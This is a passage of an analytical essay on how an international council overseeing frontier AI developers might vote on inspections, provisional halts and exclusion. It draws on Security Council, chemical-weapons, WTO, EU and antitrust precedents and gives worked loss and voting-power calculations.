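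The best-known recusal rule, Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. The rule doesn't cover sanctions or military action, so a permanent member may lawfully veto sanctions against itself. Members rarely apply it even to the votes it does cover. The last clear case was in 1960, when Argentina did not take part in the vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, and Norway objected that Russia should have abstained.

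Members can usually contest whether a case is a "dispute", who the parties are and which chapter of the Charter applies, and no neutral body settles these questions before the vote. An AI agreement could avoid this problem with an automatic trigger. For example, a developer could lose its vote on a case as soon as the council opens an investigation.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe normally decided by consensus, but in January 1992 it adopted an exception that diplomats call "consensus minus one". The other members could act without a state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of the organization's commitments on human rights and democracy. In July 1992 they used this rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia didn't return until 2000.

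This precedent applies poorly to covert breaches, which are almost never "clear" when the council first has to act. The exception also allowed only political steps outside the violator's territory, so it could not have authorised an inspection or a halt.

### When two accused members protect each other

Consensus minus one fails if even one other member reliably sides with the violator. After 2022, members of the OSCE, the conference's successor, could not expect to use the rule against Russia because Belarus could block it.

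The European Union had the same problem with Hungary and Poland. Under Article 7 of the EU Treaty, the member states can suspend some of a country's rights, including its vote, for seriously and persistently breaching the Union's values. The accused country doesn't vote, but all the others must first agree that the breach exists. The European Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to block sanctions against the other, and neither case reached a sanctions vote while both were in office.

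The EU made more progress with a regulation that protects its budget and requires only a qualified majority, so no single ally of Hungary could block a decision. In December 2022, EU governments used the regulation to freeze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding.

Suppose developer B is also under investigation and always votes to clear A. Under unanimity, the council can never find against A. Under a five-vote rule, five of the other six members must vote against A, and the share of breaches caught falls from 85% to 66%. Recusing B doesn't help if the council still requires five votes, because the same six members must supply them. If the council lowers the requirement to four of six, it catches 90% of breaches, but a four-to-two vote implies only a 46% chance of guilt, below the 75% threshold for exclusion.

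Replacing B with a neutral substitute would be better, because the council would still have seven voters and the earlier calculations would still hold. The council should also require some evidence before it removes B's vote. Otherwise A, or a rival that wants A halted, could change the result by accusing a member it expected to vote against what it wanted.

### The rivals

A two-week halt delays A's next model by about as long, which gives its rivals time to win customers and recruit staff. The four rivals are a simple majority, so they can order a halt without any government's agreement.

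In the earlier table of members' interests, a rival that gains customers from a halt wants one whenever the chance of guilt exceeds 3%. Since the prior chance of guilt was 5%, four such rivals would vote to halt A before anyone had accused it.

Requiring more votes helps less than one might expect. If all four rivals always vote for a halt, a five-vote rule halts an innocent A whenever at least one of the three governments is mistaken. With governments that are right 80% of the time, this happens in 49% of cases where A is innocent. A six-vote rule reduces the figure to 10%, but only because two of the three governments must then vote for a halt, just as they would in a majority vote without the rivals.

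Rivals may also be too lenient. A developer that is close to the ceiling itself may want a weak council, and one that expects to be accused next year may want A to owe it a favour. A rival's vote is weaker evidence when it matches the rival's bias. Suppose each rival votes honestly half the time and votes for a halt regardless of the evidence the other half. It would then vote against a guilty A 90% of the time and against an innocent A 60% of the time. Its vote against A would multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.5, but its vote to clear A would divide them by four, as much as an unbiased member's would. Four rivals' votes against A would together be only slightly stronger evidence than one neutral government's vote.

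Rival developers train similar models, so they can probably judge better than most officials whether broken logs could explain a gap of 30 million chip-hours. The council needs that expertise but could get it through testimony, without giving them a vote. Developers also have a legal reason not to vote.

### Why antitrust law makes rivals risky judges

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause in developing and releasing AI models looks a lot like one.

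Another problem is that the council's members would be acting together against a competitor. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress manufacturers had tried to stop competitors from copying their designs by agreeing not to sell to shops that stocked the copies. Their guild employed investigators, held hearings and fined members that broke its rules. The Court ruled against the guild and said it would have done so even if the copying had been illegal. It objected that the guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. A council of developers that investigated A and cut off its chips would closely fit that description.

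Courts are more lenient when a voluntary group expels a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that this wasn't illegal *per se* unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. Excluding A from the agreement might avoid *per se* treatment if A lost only its vote. If A also lost access to chips, the case for *per se* treatment would be much stronger.

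Safety isn't a reliable defence either. Felstead explains that engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would affect outsiders. But a developer's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who needn't follow federal policy. The commitments and checks that make a pause effective would also help plaintiffs prove that an agreement existed.

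*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a commercial interest can take over a safety vote. A private association wrote an electrical safety code that many American governments adopted. An expert panel had approved plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which threatened steel pipe makers. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying of governments and said such associations need procedures that prevent bias by members with an economic interest in stifling competition. If the council's experts cleared A, a majority of A's rivals shouldn't be able to overturn that finding.

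A body that competitors control can be subject to antitrust law even if it has official status. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that such a board was immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. The ruling applies to American states, but it suggests that adding a few governments to an international council in which rivals have a majority may not shield it from antitrust law.

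European law raises similar difficulties. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In its 2023 judgment on the football Super League, the EU's Court of Justice held that organisations that both run competitions and decide whether rivals may start their own must use criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The council would be in a similar position, so it would need to set its evidence thresholds in writing before any case.

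### What relief did the laboratories seek?

AI companies have asked for less legal protection than a voting council would need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), the essay that set out his plan for joint limits, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked more specifically that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

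OpenAI disagreed that this was urgent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, these talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow or stop development. The companies may therefore have disagreed less about the law than about what they wanted to do together. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

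Federal officials were mostly unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because each could protect them from new competitors. Some smaller competitors agreed. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but his company would have good reason to worry about a council of five large developers.

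The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats as a possible model, but notes that it may not settle whether developers can coordinate on the pace of development or release dates. In July 2026, the department also resumed giving companies advance opinions. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that it withdrew a 1987 opinion the following month, so a developer might hesitate to rely on one for long.

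In a narrower proposal before Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff wanted to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The House passed its version of the bill, but the Senate was still deadlocked in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still proposing additions to the final text as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No antitrust exemption for AI safety appears to have become law by then.

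The request did attract a lawsuit. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's plan. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but consider the alleged agreement unlawful. An agreement would be far easier to prove from a recorded vote to halt a competitor than from public endorsements, which may not be enough.

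Even the Banks–Schiff proposal would cover only part of the council's work. Developer B could perhaps share evidence that A had lost control of a model, but voting to stop A is very different. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because developers that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) moved in this direction by outlining legislation that would include speed limits.

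### The home government

Suppose A is based in government 1's territory. That government may depend on A for jobs, tax revenue or military software, which could bias its vote. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, found strong evidence that the court's judges similarly favour the states that appoint them. If government 1 always voted to clear A, the five-vote rule would catch 66% of breaches, the same as when developer B shields A.

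But government 1 may be the only member with the legal power to make A comply. If it takes no part in the decision, it may feel little obligation to carry it out. It may also have the most to lose from a breach if A's data centres and most of A's users are on its territory.

Automatic recusal would also repeatedly exclude the same government. The four companies in the September lawsuit are all American, so the United States couldn't vote in a case against any of them. It probably wouldn't join on those terms, and the other members probably couldn't enforce much without it.

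Separate votes on the finding and the measure can reduce this conflict. Government 1 could give evidence on whether A exceeded the ceiling but leave the finding to others, since its legal powers don't make it a better judge of that question. It could then vote on the measure, where its willingness to act matters. If it refused to enforce a halt after an independent finding, it would have to defend that choice publicly instead of claiming that the evidence was weak.

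### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the average loss per case under four ways of voting on a provisional halt. It uses the earlier figures: a 5% prior probability of a breach, a loss of 1 for a wrongful halt and 9 for a missed breach, and unbiased members who are right 80% of the time. "Half biased" means that each rival votes for a halt half the time regardless of the evidence and votes honestly the rest of the time. Under separate majorities, a halt requires the votes of three of the four rivals and two of the three governments. Never halting would give an average loss of 0.45.

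| Rule | Rivals honest | Rivals half biased | Rivals always vote to halt | Rivals always vote to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Five of seven | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Separate majorities | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Two of three governments | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A simple majority of all seven council members is the best rule if the rivals vote honestly and the worst if they don't. If the rivals always vote to halt, this rule does twice as much damage as having no council.

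**If developers advise and governments decide**, the result doesn't depend on the rivals' honesty. Requiring two of three governments to vote for a halt would catch 90% of breaches and wrongly halt 10% of innocent developers. Exclusion would need all three votes, and a developer that all three vote against has a 77% chance of being guilty. The weakness is having so few judges, particularly if one is A's home government. This option also has the lowest antitrust risk, because American law largely protects companies that petition governments, even jointly and for selfish reasons.

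**Separate majorities** of developers and governments stop either group from acting without the other's support. The International Seabed Authority uses a rule of this kind. Forethought describes a council with several chambers, in which substantive decisions need two thirds of all votes and a majority in each chamber. For the AI council, the rule works well as long as the rivals are biased towards halts. If the developers decide to protect one another, they can block any decision. The antitrust problem also remains, because developers would still vote on whether a competitor may continue its work.

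**Independent experts** could take the rivals' four seats in the vote on the finding. If they were also right 80% of the time and judged independently, the council would have seven unbiased voters again, and the average loss of a simple majority would return to 0.05. Felstead considers a related arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can trigger a pause. This is easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between developers, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. The council also might not find many experts who know how to train frontier models but own no shares in the companies that do.

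**Weighted votes** mainly serve to persuade powerful members to join, and they reduce bias only if biased members get less weight. Weighting votes by chip count would be easy, but it would give A's largest rivals the most influence. The council could instead give each government two votes and each rival one, and require six of the ten votes to order a halt. The three governments could then order one on their own, while the four rivals would need at least one government's support.

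### How much power does a vote carry?

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has only about a sixth of the votes, but it can block the most important decisions alone because they need 85%.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a better measure in 1954. It is based on every order in which the council's members could join the side in favour of a halt, one at a time. Seven members can join in 5,040 different orders. In each order, the member whose arrival completes a winning group is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

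Suppose a halt needs five of seven votes and two governments have vetoes. A member without a veto is pivotal only if it arrives fifth and both veto-holders arrive before it. It arrives fifth in one seventh of the orders, and both veto-holders come earlier in 40% of those (4/6 × 3/5). Its index is therefore 0.4 / 7, or 5.7%. The five members without vetoes together have 28.6% of the power, which leaves 35.7% for each veto-holder.

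| Governments with a veto | Power of each veto-holder | Power of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.3% |
| One | 42.9% | 9.5% |
| Two | 35.7% | 5.7% |
| Three | 29.5% | 2.9% |

When two members hold vetoes, each has more than six times the voting power of an ordinary member, although every member casts one vote. The gap is much wider in the UN Security Council, where the same method gives each of the five permanent members 19.6% of the voting power and each of the ten elected members 0.19%.

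The index treats every order as equally likely, which is unrealistic if some members always vote together. If the four rivals vote as a bloc, they hold 100% of the power under a simple majority, so the governments' votes never matter. They hold 75% under a five-vote rule and 50% in the ten-vote scheme that gives governments two votes each.

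## What should happen before the vote, and if it fails?

A motion can fall short of the votes it needs because members split, abstain or wait for instructions from home. The council therefore needs a default outcome for when a motion fails, and the choice of default can matter as much as the number of votes required.

### Votes to start and votes to lift

A provisional halt of developer A could follow one of two rules. Under the first, the halt starts only if four of the seven members vote for it. Under the second, it starts automatically and ends only if four members vote to lift it. The two rules give the same result if all seven members vote, but can differ if some don't.

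Suppose each member is right 80% of the time, as before, but fails to vote in time in 30% of cases.

| Rule | Guilty developers halted | Innocent developers halted |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule, everyone votes | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Four votes to start, some absent | 62.9% | 0.9% |
| Four votes to lift, some absent | 99.1% | 37.1% |

A sensible default is whatever the evidence available before the vote would justify on its own. At the 5% prior, and with the earlier losses of 1 for a wrongful halt and 9 for a missed breach, the average loss per case is 0.18 if a halt needs votes to start and 0.36 if it is automatic and needs votes to lift. If the former employee's report has already raised the probability of a breach to 34%, and the members vote on fresh evidence, the losses become 1.16 and 0.27, so the automatic halt is much better. The better default changes because 5% is below the 10% evidence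 threshold for a halt and 34% is above it.

The default also determines who has to find allies. If a halt needs five votes to start, A avoids it if three members oppose the halt or don't turn up. If the halt starts automatically and needs five votes to lift, A must persuade five members to vote for lifting it.

### Inspections under two treaties

Two arms-control treaties use opposite defaults for inspecting a state that others suspect of cheating. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. Members may vote against it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused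 take no part in the decision, and the Council may not delay the inspectors while it deliberates.

The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. Eleven members can therefore prevent a block, as Greengarden (2020) points out in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, nine are enough, because those two can't vote but still count towards "all its members".

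Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996), by contrast, an inspection needs at least 30 votes from the 51 members of the Executive Council, which has 96 hours to decide. If it gets fewer, preparations stop. Once an inspection is under way, the inspectors report within 25 days, and their work then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Drilling for samples, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried these rules in a real case.

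If the example council copied the chemical rule, an inspection of A would proceed unless six of the seven members objected. Under the test-ban rule, it would need five votes in favour. If each member were equally likely to support or oppose the inspection, it would go ahead 94% of the time under the first rule and 23% under the second.

The chemical rule suits a decision that members must make in 12 hours. They can hardly study the evidence in that time, so their votes mostly reflect who is friendly with whom. The probability of a breach therefore stays close to its level after the report, 34%, which is far above the 2% threshold for a mild step. The convention requires more agreement for other decisions. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its members, while the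 conference of all member states seeks consensus first. He cites the view that the Council votes because suspected breaches need prompt decisions, and requiring consensus could easily block them.

### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

It is hard to think of a voting rule much more favourable to inspections than the chemical one. Yet no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the convention.)

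In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France knew enough about three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons to bomb them, but they never asked for a challenge inspection of those sites. Fear of losing the vote is a poor explanation, because Greengarden names twelve Council members that would probably have supported a challenge inspection of Syria, and only eleven were needed.

Accusers have several reasons not to request an inspection. They must give the information behind their suspicion, which may expose a source. Greengarden cites the chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, who suggested that this risk may be why the United States accused Iran publicly in 2000 without requesting an inspection. The accused state might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can present the result as proof of innocence, even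 though a passed inspection may only halve the probability of guilt, as in the earlier example of A.

A second default favours the accused. The accuser proposes a perimeter around the site, and the accused may propose a different one. If they still disagree after 72 hours of talks at the site, the accused's perimeter becomes final. A state that can't stop an inspection may therefore be able to keep the inspectors away from the building they most need to see.

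Members have also had less confrontational options. The OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and other countries. Trapp describes how the OPCW avoided calling administrative failures "non-compliance" so as not to create animosity. In March 2026 France and other states formally requested clarification, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) records. A state that receives such a request has ten days to answer.

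In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Arms Control Association, 2001), Tucker already blamed a lack of political will to confront suspected violators, and warned that the procedure would become more politically charged the longer states left it unused. The OPCW (2025) has told its members that its staff "cannot initiate any investigation", so the inspectors can't solve this problem for them.

Syria shows how long a breach can stay hidden. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in May 2026, well over a year after President Bashar al-Assad fell, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that he had hidden from them. A challenge inspection might not have found them, since an accuser has to name a site to inspect.

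The example council could avoid some of these problems if the agreement required an inspection whenever the gap in a developer's registry exceeded the 24 million chip-hours that a forbidden run needs. A's gap of 30 million would then trigger an inspection without any member having to make an accusation, reveal a source or risk retaliation. Developers would probably try to keep their gaps just below the limit, so inspectors should also be able to start an inspection themselves.

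The inspectors would also need permission to enter. As of May 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW which points of entry its inspectors should use, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. Developers could settle the equivalent questions, such as site passes and access to logs, when they join the agreement.

### When rulings pass unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization's default is even stronger. Its members adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it, a rule called *reverse consensus*. Rejection would require the agreement of the government that won the case, so adoption is practically automatic. Under the earlier GATT rules, adoption required consensus, so the losing government could block it.

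Appointing the organisation's appeal judges requires ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges were exceeding their powers. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear new appeals.

Governments can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can leave the case unresolved by appealing to a body that has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case to the European Union over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the agreement doesn't bind members that haven't joined it.

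The United States weakened the system without having to block a ruling. In the example council, a government that wanted to protect A could likewise accept automatic inspections and then refuse to appoint inspectors or approve their budget. The agreement should therefore set defaults for appointments and budgets too. For instance, inspectors could stay in office until the council replaces them, and last year's budget could continue until members agree on a new one.

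The EU uses a weaker form of the same idea, the *reverse qualified majority*, for penalties on euro-area countries that run excessive budget deficits. Governments had protected one another under the ordinary rule, as in November 2003, when they put the deficit procedures for France and Germany on hold against the European Commission's advice. Since 2011, a penalty that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro-area governments rejects it within ten days.

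Even so, no country appears to have paid a fine for an excessive deficit. In July 2016 Spain and Portugal faced fines of up to 0.2% of national income, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the other governments accepted this. The new default had made it harder for governments to block a penalty, but the Commission could still decline to propose one, and it had its own political reasons to be lenient.

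EU governments fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. Misreporting resembles a secret breach of safety commitments, and governments had to approve the fine by an ordinary vote. Clear evidence and a modest penalty may have mattered more than what would happen if the vote failed.

### How the Iran snapback turned the veto around

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to end its sanctions in return. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which put the agreement into effect, if a participant reported "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return, or "snap back", unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution,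 but none could veto the return of the sanctions.

France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in 2025, after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted in June that Iran was in breach of its nuclear obligations.

1. On 28 August they notified the Council, which started the 30 days.
2. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides didn't reach a deal.
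3. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the relief, which South Korea had submitted as that month's president. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained.
4. On 26 September Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also received four votes in favour and nine against.
5. On the evening of 27 September, New York time, the 30 days ended and the sanctions returned.

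A resolution needs nine votes, so the relief would have failed even if no state had a veto. But the reversal still mattered, because Russia and China could have blocked new sanctions under the ordinary procedure. With the question reversed, they needed nine votes and the consent of the three Western permanent members to continue the relief.

Russia and China denied that the Europeans had validly started the procedure, arguing that the three governments had skipped steps in the agreement's dispute process and had not kept their own commitments under it. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired as planned and that the old sanctions were not in force. Russia's ambassador to the UN said that Council members would be living in "parallel realities". Although the procedure had prevented Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, they could still ignore them.

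An earlier attempt had failed because of a dispute over who could start the procedure. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore the sanctions, two years after it had left the agreement. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

When every step after the first is automatic, opponents have a strong reason to contest the first. If the council adopted a snapback for A, it should specify who may file a notice, what evidence the notice must include and whether A must first have a chance to answer. It should also name an arbitrator who can settle disputes about the notice within a day or two.

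Resolution 2231 also required the Council's president to submit a draft if no member proposed one within ten days, so members couldn't avoid a vote by leaving the matter off the agenda.

### When continuing needs permission

A veto over halting lets one member keep A's run going. But if A needs every member's permission to train a large model, a deadlock stops the work, and one cautious member can block it without persuading the others.

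If any one of the seven members can veto continuing the run, and each is right 80% of the time, they will stop practically every guilty developer but also 79% of innocent ones. The average loss is 0.75 per case, compared with 0.45 for never halting anyone and 0.05 for an ordinary four-vote rule. The veto does better than the four-vote rule only if missing a breach is at least 430 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Some people believe certain training runs are that dangerous, but a rival could also use its veto to stop A from ever releasing a new model.

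Requiring permission by majority vote is more reasonable. Suppose a developer needs four of seven votes before it starts a training run above a certain size. Refusing permission before the run starts does less harm than halting it later, because the developer has not yet committed its chips or promised customers a release date. If members are slow to decide, the developer has to wait, so it has a reason to answer their questions quickly.

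A permission rule doesn't prevent a covert breach, because a developer that intends to cheat won't ask for permission, but it makes one easier to prove. Inspectors who discover a large undeclared run need to show only that A had no permission for it. The council then has less need to argue about what an ambiguous safety commitment means, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Halting A before the vote

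A forbidden run on 20,000 chips could finish while members are still consulting their lawyers, so someone should be able to order a provisional halt before the council votes.

American federal courts have a comparable power: they can issue temporary restraining orders. A judge may issue one without hearing the other side if specific facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise occur. The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, and any longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. The restrained party can ask the judge to lift the order after giving the requesting party two days' notice. The requesting party must normally provide security, which is money to cover the restrained party's losses if the order proves wrong.

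**Who may order a halt?** The council could give this power to its chief inspector. If the inspector is neutral and right 80% of the time, a judgement against A raises the probability of guilt from 5% to 17%, enough for a halt. A single rival shouldn't have this power, because an accusation from one of the half-biased rivals described earlier raises the probability only to 7%, below the threshold. Accusations from two such rivals would raise it to 10.6%, barely above the threshold, if they reached their judgements independently, which they may not.

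**On what evidence?** The inspector should write down at least one specific fact about A and explain why waiting is dangerous. Secret intelligence will cause arguments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* recounts that some states in the test-ban talks didn't want information from countries' own monitoring systems to justify an inspection request, because they expected the states with the best systems to use them in a discriminatory way. The treaty does recognise such information. The council could accept it too, provided the chief inspector sees the material instead of relying on a government's summary.

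**What should the order stop?** The order should stop only the suspect run. A can save the partly trained model and resume later. Stopping 20,000 chips for 14 days idles 6.72 million chip-hours, which would cost about $13 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Stopping all of A's 100,000 chips would cost five times as much and cut off its customers. If inspectors can't tell which chips are training the suspect model, they may have to halt more chips, which raises W and therefore the evidence threshold.

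Someone other than the inspector who issued the order should give A a hearing within two or three days. This reviewer would decide only whether the evidence meets the threshold and whether a narrower order would be enough, not whether A is guilty.

**Who pays if A is innocent?** Requiring the accuser to pay would deter true accusations as well as false ones, and members of the chemical convention already request too few inspections. Under Article IX, the convention's Executive Council considers charging the accuser for an inspection only if the request was an abuse. The example council could follow this rule and pay for inspections that result from honest mistakes out of a fund to which all members contribute.

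Given the earlier figure of a 17% chance of guilt after a passed inspection, about one compensation payment in six would go to a developer that broke its commitments. This is a reason to cover only documented costs, such as idle chips, and not the profits A says it would have made. Compensation also doesn't reduce the total loss much, because it moves money to A without recovering the lost computing time.

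### Should a halt expire or last?

After the inspector orders a halt, members need a rule for ending it. The halt could end after a fixed time unless four members vote to keep it (*expires unless confirmed*), or stay in force until four members vote to lift it (*lasts unless reversed*).

With an expiring halt, A benefits from delay if it is guilty. In early 2017 Syria had ten days' notice of an inspection of a research centre near Damascus, then postponed it by about four weeks, citing security reasons. Greengarden suggests that Syria could have used the time to move evidence. If A did the same, a 14-day halt would end before the inspectors got in. A lasting halt gives A a reason to cooperate, but a rival that gains customers while A is idle then has a reason to delay the vote.

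On the earlier figures, if members miss 30% of votes, an expiring halt releases 37% of guilty developers and a lasting halt holds 37% of innocent ones. At a 34% probability of guilt, releasing the guilty does more harm while the halt is short, but the loss to an innocent developer grows with time. If that loss grows by 0.5 a week, as in the earlier examples, a lasting halt becomes the worse choice after a little over nine weeks.

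The council could therefore use both defaults in turn. For the first two weeks, the inspector's order would stand unless four members voted to lift it. After that, it would expire unless four members voted to continue it. Given these figures, the switch could come later than two weeks, but an early vote makes members look at the evidence while the inspectors are still collecting it. The vote should happen automatically on a fixed date, as under Resolution 2231.

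### Abuse and endless renewal

A rival might request a halt just before developer A releases a model, then request another a month later. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers only limited reassurance. Its drafters included safeguards against abusive requests for inspections, but states have been too cautious to make any. Companies may be less cautious, because they compete for customers and could profit from a halt even if the accusation fails.

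The chief inspector would be the main safeguard, since rivals could request a halt but not order one. A second halt should also require new evidence. If the reviewer finds that a member knowingly made a false accusation, the council could bar that member for a year from requesting halts. A mistaken accusation shouldn't lead to this penalty, or members would stop reporting weak but useful signs of a breach.

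Endless renewal is harder to prevent. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 limits a presidential emergency to one year, but the president can renew it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, it has needed either the president's signature or two thirds of each house to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress didn't override either veto.

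An expiry date is weak protection if the person who ordered a halt can also renew it. The chief inspector should therefore have no power to renew a halt, and members should need more votes to renew it the longer it lasts.

Repeated short extensions can lead even honest members to halt A's work for longer than the evidence justifies. Suppose the inspectors always expect to finish in two more weeks. Each two-week extension then causes an innocent A a loss of 1 and seems to need only a 10% probability of guilt. After six such periods, A has been idle for twelve weeks, which would have required a 40% probability if members had known the length at the start. Members can avoid this by comparing the evidence with the total length of the halt. On the earlier figures, a vote of four to three implies a 17% chance of guilt, which justifies a total of just under four weeks. Anything longer should need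 five votes.

A fixed limit, perhaps twelve weeks, would force the council to either make a finding or let A resume. A guilty developer might try to wait out the limit, so days when A keeps the inspectors out should not count towards it.

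## How does the voting rule affect joining, cheating and enforcement?

The calculations so far assume that developer A has a 5% chance of cheating under every voting rule. But developers can consider the rule when deciding whether to join and whether to exceed the ceiling. More developers will cheat if the rule lets most violators escape, and fewer will join if it often punishes innocent developers.

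### When does cheating pay?

Let *G* be A's gain from a secret breach and *S* its loss from a sanction. A suffers the sanction only if the council detects the breach, with probability *d*, and then finds the votes to act, with probability *v*. Cheating doesn't pay if

d × v × S > G.

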